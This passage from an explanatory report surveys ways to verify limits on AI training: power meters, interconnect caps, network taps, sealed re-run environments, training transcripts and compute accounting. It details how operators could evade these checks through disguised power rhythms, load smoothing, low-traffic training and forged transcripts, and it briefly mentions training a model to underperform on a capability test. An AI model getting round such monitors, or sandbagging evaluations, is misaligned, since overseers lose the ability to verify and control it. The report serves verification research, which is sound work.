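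With this test, the verifier detected within six hours every run using the disguise with 267 percent overhead. For the disguise with less overhead, it detected 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent after a day. Watching longer would hardly help with the remaining 13 percent, because for nearly all of them the product didn't tend to grow. The 87 percent is an average over runs whose rhythms Kimpson and colleagues chose at random. Some rhythms were much harder to detect than others, so an operator who deliberately chose one of those would presumably escape detection more often.

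### What could mislead the meter

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that produce a similar rhythm without training a model, including inference requests that arrive in regular bursts and a circuit that adjusts a chip's power. Every detector they tried labeled at least 97 percent of these recordings as training. An honest company might cause false alarms like these by reserving some servers for prefill or processing large batches of text overnight. The verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms for each facility, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of them.

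Power use during real training can also cycle more slowly than the tracker can detect. The tracker covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tracker could cover slower cycles with longer frames.

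A more serious problem is that data centers have good reasons to smooth out their power use, because large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a company paper, reports that the company's smoothing software completely removed the pulses from training on one cluster while slowing the work by less than 3 percent. The software uses extra electricity, and the company didn't test whether a sensitive detector could still find a trace of the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated partial smoothing but not a completely flat load, so hiding training may carry a smaller penalty than the 93 percent they found for their best disguise.

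They suggest placing a second meter closer to the chips if a battery or similar device does the smoothing. That wouldn't help if software does it, because the chips' own power draw would already be smooth. An agreement might have to regulate smoothing, or require the operator to switch it off at times the verifier chooses, but grid operators could object to that.

Training spread over several sites might be recognizable from outside the data centers. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses readings that electricity companies already take at substations once a second. Its index measures how closely the loads at *N* substations move together. If every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the index is (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *N*. With three substations, it is 0.33 when the loads are unrelated and 0.87 when the correlation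 is 0.8. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the index on a simulated grid with three data centers. They wanted to help grid operators plan reserves and didn't consider a data center operator who tries to hide training.

### How much work the total energy leaves room for

A meter also records total energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this measurement only weakly limits how much hidden computing is possible. The energy for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

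Suppose the company declares 1,000 units of work, and an honest run could use between 0.8 and 1.2 joules per unit. The verifier has to accept any total up to 1,200 joules. If the work really took 800 joules, the company has 400 left for hidden work. At 0.5 joules per unit, it could do 800 hidden units. In general, ignoring cooling and other overhead,

hidden work ≤ declared work × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost per hidden unit.

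If the verifier could narrow the honest range to between 0.98 and 1.02 joules, only 80 hidden units would fit.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 chips that a power reading alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. This is an upper limit that an operator might never reach, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

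The limit fell to 5.9 percent in the most favorable case, in which the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and measure its energy use. The company could still do as much undeclared work as 590 of its chips can handle, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks at the rate used earlier. The calculation also assumes a perfect meter and that the declared work really took place, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means.

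### Comparing the three detectors

| Study | Access the verifier needs | Evidence | What the method could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A guarded probe on every chip | Real current from one H200 running 17 models | Disguises unlike those in its training data |
| Kimpson | A guarded probe on every chip, and supervised recordings of all declared work | Real current from one H200 running one small model | Training that resembles declared work or got into the reference |
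| Kimpson and colleagues | A guarded meter on the facility's supply | Simulated power | Small runs, rhythms outside the search range and smoothed loads |

The facility meter requires the least from the operator, and it suits a ban on large training runs better than a ban on all training. In the main simulations, one training run took 90 percent of the power available for AI work, and Kimpson and colleagues tested no share smaller than 20 percent. Fine-tuning on eight of the company's 10,000 chips would use less than a tenth of a percent of that power. A probe on one of those eight chips would be much more likely to detect it.

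Both probe studies tested only a single chip, and their probes missed the current that reaches the card through its slot in the server. The card they used has its own power cable, whereas the H200s in large training servers usually sit on a shared circuit board, where a probe would have to be fitted differently. When several chips work on one model, they pause to exchange data during both inference and training. These pauses would change the current in ways neither detector has been tested on.

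No one has tried any of these detectors on a real facility with many chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulation with measurements of training on several chips, but they don't yet have the equipment.

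## Limiting and recording traffic between chips

A verifier using a power meter or a telemetry classifier infers training from side effects, which an operator can try to disguise. A large training run also has to move huge amounts of data between groups of chips, over cables that a verifier can reach. The rival government could cap the traffic on those cables, making large-scale training too slow to be worth attempting, or record the traffic and make the company account for it later.

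### Why training needs so much more traffic

Training and inference differ in the traffic between copies of a model. Groups of chips that train copies of the same model have to average their gradients at every step, while groups that only answer users can work independently. During inference, only prompts and replies cross a group's boundary.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. A node, which is a server or rack of tightly connected chips, has to send that much and receive as much again at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the node's traffic is

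2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second.

For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second, and two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second.

They round these figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. If the node's connection carried only 1 megabyte a second, sending a single set of gradients would take more than two weeks.

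Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, a group of 128 H100s would have to send 131 gigabytes a second, while inference would need only 85 kilobytes a second. But some training methods use far less traffic. In published experiments with small models, one method had each group of chips take about 100 training steps on its own before exchanging results, and another compressed the exchanged numbers about 100-fold. Assuming an operator could combine both savings in full, Scher and Thiergart give a rough estimate of 13 megabytes a second for training, still about 150 times as much as inference.

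The gap also depends on the speed of inference. The 85-kilobyte figure is based on about 310 tokens a second per chip, compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 10,000. At the higher speed, a group of 128 chips would need about 2.6 megabytes a second. Faster chips also finish training steps sooner, so the gap wouldn't necessarily shrink by the same factor. But the two governments would have to revise any limit regularly.

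### From fixed sets to switchable limits

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea of an interconnect limit in 2024. They proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast connections to each other that would be hard to network with other chips. Manufacturers would have to build the restriction in. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use by putting the limit in the network equipment. A physical switch would offer two speeds, for example 400 gigabits a second for permitted training and 1 megabit a second for inference. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or with security cameras, without access to the company's code, weights or data.

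At the lower setting, training would take about 100 times as long, even with both savings above. Operators can also split a model by layers, so that groups of chips pass on intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 groups training this way under the limit would process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run for Llama.

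If the same setting were permanent, the chips would be almost unusable, because loading the Llama model would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check that they are permitted before passing them on.

A limit on traffic between groups doesn't affect training inside a group. The company's 10,000 chips would form 78 groups of 128. At the rate used earlier, one group working alone would need 62 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 226 days for 10²⁴ and a little over two days for 10²². An interconnect limit therefore suits a ban on the largest training runs much better than a ban on all training. Smaller groups would take longer to train a model, but they would also be less efficient at inference with large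 models.

### The test of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 chips, connected by ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet. They ran training and inference and measured the traffic between the servers. Scher, who had helped develop the proposal, supervised the project.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
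| Low-communication training | Almost none, apart from bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes a second |

They chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Their monitoring software also raised an alarm if more than 2 gigabytes crossed in an hour. An image service running continuously at 700 kilobytes a second would stay under the limit but set off the alarm, because it would transfer 2.5 gigabytes in an hour.

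The low-communication method was DiLoCo, in which each server trains separately for many steps, here 500, before the two combine their results. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it easily because each exchange was far above the limit. However, DiLoCo's inventors designed it to save traffic, not to evade a monitor, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own attempt at evasion naive.

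A cap would slow traffic instead of raising an alarm. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run must have lasted roughly an hour and a half, so the cap would have made DiLoCo training about 20 times slower. That is a large slowdown, but smaller than the 100-fold one Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect from a reasonable limit.

The figures for text assume that tokens are sent in compact form. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. With that formatting, the 72-chip node in the DeepSeek example would send about 144 megabytes a second, nearly as much as DiLoCo's bursts, so the company would have to add the formatting outside the limited connection.

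Sarbakysh and Moskvin also have reservations. The operator controls both the software and the computers it runs on, so even an average developer could falsify the readings. The models fit on one or two chips, whereas a commercial service may spread a model over dozens. Nobody has tested the limit on the small experiments that take up much of AI companies' computing, or on work unrelated to AI. Loading a model exceeds the limit. Traffic volume also doesn't show whether the chips are serving an approved model or another one.

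They also did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA. At 1 megabyte a second, sending a full set of new weights to the chips that generate answers would take about two weeks for a 671-billion-weight model, so the limit should still hinder the usual form of reinforcement learning. LoRA is more worrying because an adapter with 1/128 as many weights as the model, the proportion in the earlier example, would need only about three hours per exchange. An operator could use it to alter an existing model without exceeding the limit.

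### Enforcing the limit in hardware

The limit has to be enforced by hardware the operator can't reprogram, or a cheating operator could get around it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies the fast links between chips as an important point for verification and enforcement. An on-chip verifier could count the bytes leaving through each link and stop sending when the chip had used up its allowance. The chip would sign a report listing the limit and the chips in its group. The encryption in the FlexHEG interlock could also enforce the grouping.

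A network card could apply the limit without new AI chips. Amodo has built a prototype that limits each tray of chips using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. NVLink traffic bypasses network cards, but this matters less here than when keeping a complete record of a chip's work, because chips in the same group may exchange data freely. The verifier only has to make sure that no NVLink connection extends beyond the group.

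Both versions fail if the chips have another way to communicate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software monitored only the main network connection and the links inside each server. A complete system would also have to cover spare network cards and the separate network that administrators use. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden link of about 500 megabits a second, comparable to a 5G phone's connection, could be enough for distributed training. They suggest putting a metal cage around each group of chips to block radio signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections. The materials would cost an estimated 1 percent or less of the cluster's price.

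### Recording traffic with network taps

An interconnect limit restricts only the amount of traffic between chips, but a network tap copies the traffic so that a verifier can later find out what it contained. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. MIRI's overview of a complete verification system cites 60 at the German exchange in Frankfurt.

The cost of network taps depends on where they go. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Taps on the much faster connections inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of copying all of it. For a $500 million data center, that is less than $50,000 at the edge or $1 million to $7.5 million inside. Optical fiber is easier to tap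 than copper because a simple splitter can divert some of the light without delaying the rest. On copper, a device has to read the signal electronically, and Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture suitable equipment would take at least a year.

When a user asks the company's chatbot a question, the data center decrypts the question and sends it through the tap to the chips. The reply passes back through the tap on its way out. Networks carry data in small packets, and the tap hashes these in groups of a fixed size, so it doesn't have to detect where each reply begins and ends. The tap sends only the hashes to the rival government. The company receives a copy of the hashes, checks them against its own record of the traffic, and keeps the readable data and an index showing which replies belong to which hash.

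With one token per packet and 150 packets per hash, a hash that began with a 120-token reply would also cover the first 30 tokens of the next reply. If that second reply had 70 tokens, the next hash would begin with the remaining 40. If the government picked the first hash for inspection, the company would have to produce both conversations.

Larger groups of packets save storage but make each check longer. A single hash for a month's traffic would force the company to re-run a month of work. Very small groups would let the government guess their contents. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the government could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and read every reply. The *Fingerprinting* paper calculates that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. It recommends that each hash cover at least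 ten.

The company also has to store the traffic for as long as the government may ask about it. For a data center with 100,000 chips, the paper estimates that a year of replies would take up at most 1,260 petabytes, which would fill about €22.5 million of hard drives. The company's 10,000 chips would need a tenth of that. Storage could cost far more than taps at the edge, although compression and more efficient formatting would considerably reduce the amount of data.

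### A gateway without a shared trusted processor

The rival government needs the tap to report the right hashes, and the company needs it not to leak anything else. A chip that both sides trusted would meet both needs, but MIRI notes that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on shared electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The gateway design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* doesn't need such a chip. The government supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything this processor sends, so the company can recalculate the hashes and would notice any extra data. The processor might still send a secret message by varying the timing of its signals, so the company's own device receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. A second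 splitter lets the government confirm that this device hasn't changed them. The splitters are the only parts that both sides have to trust. They contain no electronics, and inspectors can examine the fused glass under a microscope.

The gateway also has to stop the company from hiding messages in the data center's ordinary traffic. Every packet has a header with addresses and other technical details, some of which the sender can choose freely. The gateway overwrites the freely chosen details with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

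If either side could choose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages of its own. Each side's device therefore picks a number and hands over a commitment to it before either device reveals its number. Suppose the company's device picks 1011 and the government's picks 0110. The gateway writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't control the result.

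The largest remaining leak is in the replies. If re-runs allow for rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The company's 10,000 chips would need almost seven weeks. The exact re-runs described earlier would largely close this leak. An operator could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but by the paper's estimate this would yield only about a thousand bits a day.

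Nobody has built the gateway. A simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center can carry 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, and the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The difficult part may be showing that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building. Even then, the gateway would keep the results of hidden work from leaving but wouldn't stop the chips from doing it.

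### Opening the sample in a sealed environment

After the government picks its hashes, the company enters the corresponding data into the sealed environment described earlier. In the design proposed in MIRI's overview, also by Cankaya, this environment consists of at least three small clusters of computers, all inside the company's data center. The company trusts one cluster, the government trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. The clusters use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

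Each cluster receives the same data and confirms that the data matches the hashes. The cluster then reassembles the conversations, re-runs them with the declared model, and checks the result against the agreed rule. The environment releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. For permitted work, the verdict may consist only of the hashes that passed.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust completely. In each cluster, a simple trusted computer therefore gives an AI chip the inputs but not the output that the company declared, so a chip that someone has tampered with can't just copy it. The trusted computer then compares the chip's output with the declared one.

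If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the environment and both sides investigate. A cluster could be rigged to give a different result in order to send the government one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such differences to tolerate.

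The environment can run new checking programs on old records, so a cheating operator can't know which tests will later be run on its data. Confirming that a model is on the approved list is straightforward, but judging whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose is harder, and MIRI suggests using AI systems as inspectors. A commenter on the overview objected that these inspectors would often raise false alarms, which could lead the government to ignore real violations. The objection is strong for rules about how a model is used but much weaker for rules about which model is running, where exact re-runs leave less room for judgment. MIRI acknowledges that it hasn't settled how to tell cheating from malfunction.

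The same commenter thought exact re-runs would force companies to rebuild much of their software. Cankaya pointed to the inference tests described earlier, in which the results were identical. This persuaded the commenter about inference but not about training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

### Choosing between limits and taps

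| | Interconnect limit | Taps at the data center's edge | Taps between groups of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | That traffic stayed below the limit | Hashes, and verdicts on a sample of inputs and outputs | The same for data exchanged inside the data center |
| Cost | A few weeks of engineering for software; no estimate for secure hardware | Less than 0.01% of the data center's cost, plus storage and the sealed environment | About 0.2–1.5%, plus storage and the sealed environment |
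| Only approved models | Can't check | Can check replies by re-running them | Can add evidence about how chips ran the model |
| No large training run | Makes one very slow | Can reveal results that leave the data center | Can reveal exchanges of gradients |
| No training at all | Can't check | Can't rule out training that stays inside | Can't rule out training within a group |
| Approved training code and data | Can't check | Can record data that enter | Could support re-runs of training steps |

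The limit would be easier for the company to accept than taps, because nobody would need to examine its users' conversations, even in a sealed environment. But the limit prevents all large-scale training, so the company would have to reserve other chips for the training it is permitted to do. Taps let the company use its chips freely, but they require it to store its traffic and reproduce its work on demand. Taps are also further from deployment, because a sealed environment that leaked even a few bits could reveal something valuable.

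The two methods work best together because each supports a different one of the company's claims. Re-runs of tapped traffic can support the claim that users get their replies from the approved model, and a limit on traffic can support the claim that the chips aren't jointly training a large model. MIRI suggests placing taps around groups of a few hundred chips, which is close to the group size Scher and Thiergart chose for their limit. If each of the 78 groups is limited to 1 megabyte a second, the taps would record at most 6.7 terabytes a day in each direction, which would fit on a few hard drives.

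## Checking a declared training run and accounting for the remaining capacity

Power meters and traffic limits suit a company that has promised not to train large models, but they are much less useful if it has permission to train one. Suppose the two governments allow a single training run of 10²⁵ operations on the 10,000 chips, using code and data that both have approved. The run takes about 29 days, and a training detector would sound its alarm the whole time. The rival government has to find out whether the company carried out the run it declared, and whether the chips did anything else.

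### Snapshots and a transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme that compares records made by the chips with records kept by the operator.

The chips' records are snapshots, like those an on-chip verifier could take. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies and hashes the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The company keeps the copy. The hash either stays on the chip, where the company can't change it, or goes to the verifier, signed by the chip. The moments are random because a company that knew them in advance could make sure the snapshots showed only permitted work.

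During the training run, the company records a transcript. The transcript contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the chips used it, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a complete copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. The company keeps the transcript and gives only hashes of it to the verifier.

The verifier then picks chips at random, and inspectors examine them in the data center or at a neutral site. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit considered physical inspections necessary because a state with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its security features. Defeating them usually damages the chip, however, and an inspector could find the damage.

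Finally, the company takes the snapshots and the transcript into a sealed environment like the one described earlier. Computers there start from a checkpoint, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the snapshot. One chip's snapshot contains only part of the model, but that part has millions or billions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to match it.

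Repeating a training step can expose a false transcript, as the one-weight model from earlier shows. Suppose the weight is 2 at one checkpoint and 2.18 at the next. If the transcript lists the training example with input 3 and right answer 9, repeating the step gives 2.18, which matches. If the company instead lists the example with input 1 and right answer 5, the gradient is −6 and the step gives 2.06, which doesn't match.

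A genuine transcript would let the verifier check compliance with many kinds of rules. It would show how much computing the run took, whether the data included forbidden material such as code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The verifier can also test the finished model in the sealed environment.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the company's chips did forbidden work. The formula used earlier for sampling replies also gives the chance that *k* checks on random chips find at least one of those involved:

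1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips did forbidden work, *f* is 1 percent. A hundred checks would then have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance. If only ten chips did, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance, and the verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. MIRI's overview lists the same figures. As with replies, the number of checks needed for a given *f* doesn't grow with the total number of chips.

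Shavit calculates *f* from the size of the run the verifier wants to catch. A run of *H* operations that lasts *T* days needs at least *H* ÷ (*aT*) chips, where *a* is the number of operations a chip performs per day. An inspected chip is incriminating only if it took a snapshot during the run. If each chip takes an average of *r* snapshots a day and the inspectors come every *M* days, then for an operator with *C* chips,

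*f* = *H* ÷ (*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*rM*)).

Suppose the company secretly carries out a run of 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. At the rate used earlier, this takes about 965 chips, or 9.6 percent of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, it has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one in 30 days. That makes *f* about 9.2 percent, and 24 inspections would have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. If the company spread the run over a year, it would need only 79 chips at a time, but inspectors would have twelve months to catch it. About 25 inspections a month would give the same 90 percent chance, so training slowly on fewer chips would hardly help the company avoid detection.

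The scheme could also work on a global scale if the runs were large. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

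These numbers depend on demanding assumptions. The verifier has to know about every chip, because it can't sample chips it doesn't know exist. Shavit proposes that governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners. A later section covers the separate problem of undeclared chips.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses forbidden work. If a check recognized it only half the time, a violation involving 1 percent of the chips would be as hard to find as one involving 0.5 percent, and the verifier would need about 600 checks instead of 300. A check can miss because the firmware failed to take a snapshot, an inspector overlooked tampering, or the company produced a convincing false transcript.

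Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the verifier couldn't draw any conclusions about those chips.

If the rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot taken before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit's calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. The company's case is easier in this respect because the governments have permitted only one run. Any snapshot of a model in training that doesn't fit that run's transcript is evidence of a violation, however early it was taken.

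### What re-running the transcript costs

Repeating the company's whole run would take another 29 days on 10,000 chips, so the verifier repeats only a random sample of the segments between checkpoints. The formula for sampling chips works for segments too. If the company trained on unapproved data in 1 percent of the segments, a verifier that checked about 300 segments would find at least one of the violations 95 percent of the time.

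The resources these checks need depend on how often the company saves a checkpoint. If its model has 100 billion weights, each checkpoint takes up about a terabyte, including the Adam optimizer's running averages.

| Checkpoints saved during the run | Time between checkpoints | Storage | Computing for 300 checks, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 1 petabyte | 30% |
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 10 petabytes | 3% |
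| 100,000 | 25 seconds | 100 petabytes | 0.3% |

The earlier estimate for storing a data center's replies works out at about €18,000 per petabyte. At that price, 10 petabytes would cost €180,000, which is little compared with the cost of 10,000 chips. The 3 percent is harder to provide, because the sealed environment needs 300 fast chips for as long as the run lasted. Shavit thought operators would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent.

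The company would also have to keep transcripts of its small experiments, because a snapshot from a small experiment looks much like one from a large run until the company explains where it came from.

### Whether a transcript can be faked

Shavit adapted the idea of re-running training segments from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for disputes about who owns a model. The person who trained the model has a transcript of the training, and a thief presumably doesn't. The verifier re-runs some segments and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the next checkpoint. It can't require an exact match unless it controls the order in which the chips add numbers, for the same reasons as in inference. Other researchers produced false transcripts that passed the test in early versions of proof-of-learning.

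Forgery is a bigger problem in verifying a treaty than in catching someone who stole a model. A thief wants to spend less on the forgery than it would cost to train the model, but a government hiding a forbidden run may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself. The government also has the real transcript to work from. Shavit called a method that could withstand such a government a proof-of-training-transcript, and left finding one as an open problem.

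Shavit suggested some partial defenses. The company could commit to its settings and the order of its data before the run starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training. The rules could also require every run to start from random weights produced by an agreed procedure, so that the company can't present the last part of a long run as a short one. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret until the company has submitted its commitments, much as nuclear inspectors don't reveal all their methods.

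None of this had produced a method that states could rely on by July 2025, when Baker and colleagues listed detecting code and data designed to deceive partial re-runs as an open problem. The commenter who accepted exact re-runs for inference raised two objections to using them for training. The first was that each training step depends on the one before, so a verifier can't check a sample with little computation. Checkpoints largely answer this, since a re-run can start from any of them. The second was that exact results aren't the norm in training, which checkpoints don't change. As long as the verifier has to tolerate small differences, a forger can exploit that tolerance to some extent.

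### Other proofs of training

Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, checks which data produced a model. One of its tests relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the company says it was trained on most recently, the company probably used something else. The test needs only forward passes, so it takes about a third of the computation per token that repeating the training would. It works better for confirming the declared data than for finding a small amount of secret data, because the verifier doesn't know what secret text to test.

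With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the company could prove that it produced its model by applying an agreed procedure to data it has committed to. Nobody else would have to repeat the training or see the data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), one such system, ZkAudit, also lets auditors later ask questions about the data or the weights, which the company answers with further proofs. An auditor might ask whether the data contained a particular document.

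Such proofs are much harder to produce for training than for inference, because the company has to prove a forward pass, a backward pass and an update for every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and leading language models are far larger than this network.

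The proofs also don't protect everything the company wants to keep secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training procedure, often a trade secret, is essentially written into the proof or the program that checks it. Fine-tuning is easier to prove than a full training run because it involves far fewer steps, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to prove both the fine-tuning and where its data came from.

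Liang and colleagues have the company prove the finished model's test score, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the company has committed to the model's weights, so the company can't prepare the model for them. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

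A proof like this would help enforce a rule on what models can do, such as a maximum score on a test of hacking skills. It would not show how much computing the company used or which data it trained on. A low score could also mean that the company had trained the model to do badly on that kind of test. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a very difficult open problem.

| Method | What it could establish | Cost | Main weakness |
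|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | That the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | Storing checkpoints and repeating a sample of segments | Early versions were forgeable |
| Proof-of-training-data | That the model trained on the declared data | Mostly forward passes on a sample of the data | May miss small amounts of extra data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That an agreed procedure and committed data produced the weights | About 15 minutes per step for a small network | Impractical for large language models |
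| Zero-knowledge proof about the finished model | The model's score on tests the auditor chooses | About two minutes for a medium-sized model | No evidence about the training |

For a fine-tuning run, the certificates from protected hardware in the PAL\*M experiments serve a similar purpose with far less overhead, if the verifier trusts that hardware.

### Compute accounting

All four methods start with a model the company has declared. To look for undeclared work, the verifier can add up the declared work and calculate how much more computing the chips could have done. This compute accounting, mentioned earlier, relies on a register of what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart warn that with most ways of classifying a chip's work, it is difficult to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

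Suppose the permitted run is over and the company's chips are serving users again. Together they generate 7 million tokens a second, and re-runs of sampled replies confirm that the approved model produced them. If each chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second, declared inference accounts for 7,000 chips, or 70 percent of the company's capacity.

The other 30 percent may have an innocent explanation. Demand drops at night, chips break down, and a company needs spare capacity to answer quickly at busy times. But the spare capacity is equivalent to 3,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in less than ten days and one of 10²⁵ in 96 days. Training would be less efficient if the capacity came in short gaps between users' requests, but even at half speed it would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three weeks.

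The verifier also doesn't know whether the unexplained share is 30 percent. The calculation assumed that a chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second, but the actual rate depends on the model, the length of the conversations, the batch size and the software. If better software lets each chip generate 1,250 tokens a second, the declared replies take only 5,600 chips, and 44 percent of the capacity is unexplained. If each chip can generate only 875, the replies take 8,000 chips, and 20 percent is unexplained.

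| Unexplained share of 10,000 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 20% | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 30% | 10 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 44% | 7 days | 66 days | 1.8 years |

A cautious verifier has to assume the fastest plausible speed, because a company hiding a training run could use excellent software and claim it was mediocre. Even a company that appears fully occupied could therefore have spare chips. If its declared work takes up all 10,000 chips at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the same work would take up only 8,000 chips at 1,250, leaving 2,000 that could be used for hidden training.

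Accounting can therefore support a high limit much better than a low one. In the example, the verifier could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations within a year even if 44 percent of the capacity were unexplained. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ within a year, it would have to get the unexplained share below 0.8 percent, so it would need to know the highest possible speed to within about 1 percent. Current knowledge is far less precise. In Yin and Wang's tests of confidential computing, changing a single scheduling setting raised throughput by 16 percent.

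Baker and colleagues list this estimate of the best achievable speed, and of the electrical power used at that speed, among the unsolved research problems. The verifier can use a power meter to get a second total to compare with the declaration, but even the best-case margin of 5.9 percent calculated earlier is too wide to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations.

Repeated work adds to the uncertainty about how much computing a training run took. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them for the backward pass. After a crash, they repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. The finished weights are the same whether or not this happened, so a re-run can confirm the weights but not how much computing the original run took. A cautious verifier would count only the operations the result required, unless the company had other evidence of the repeated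 work.

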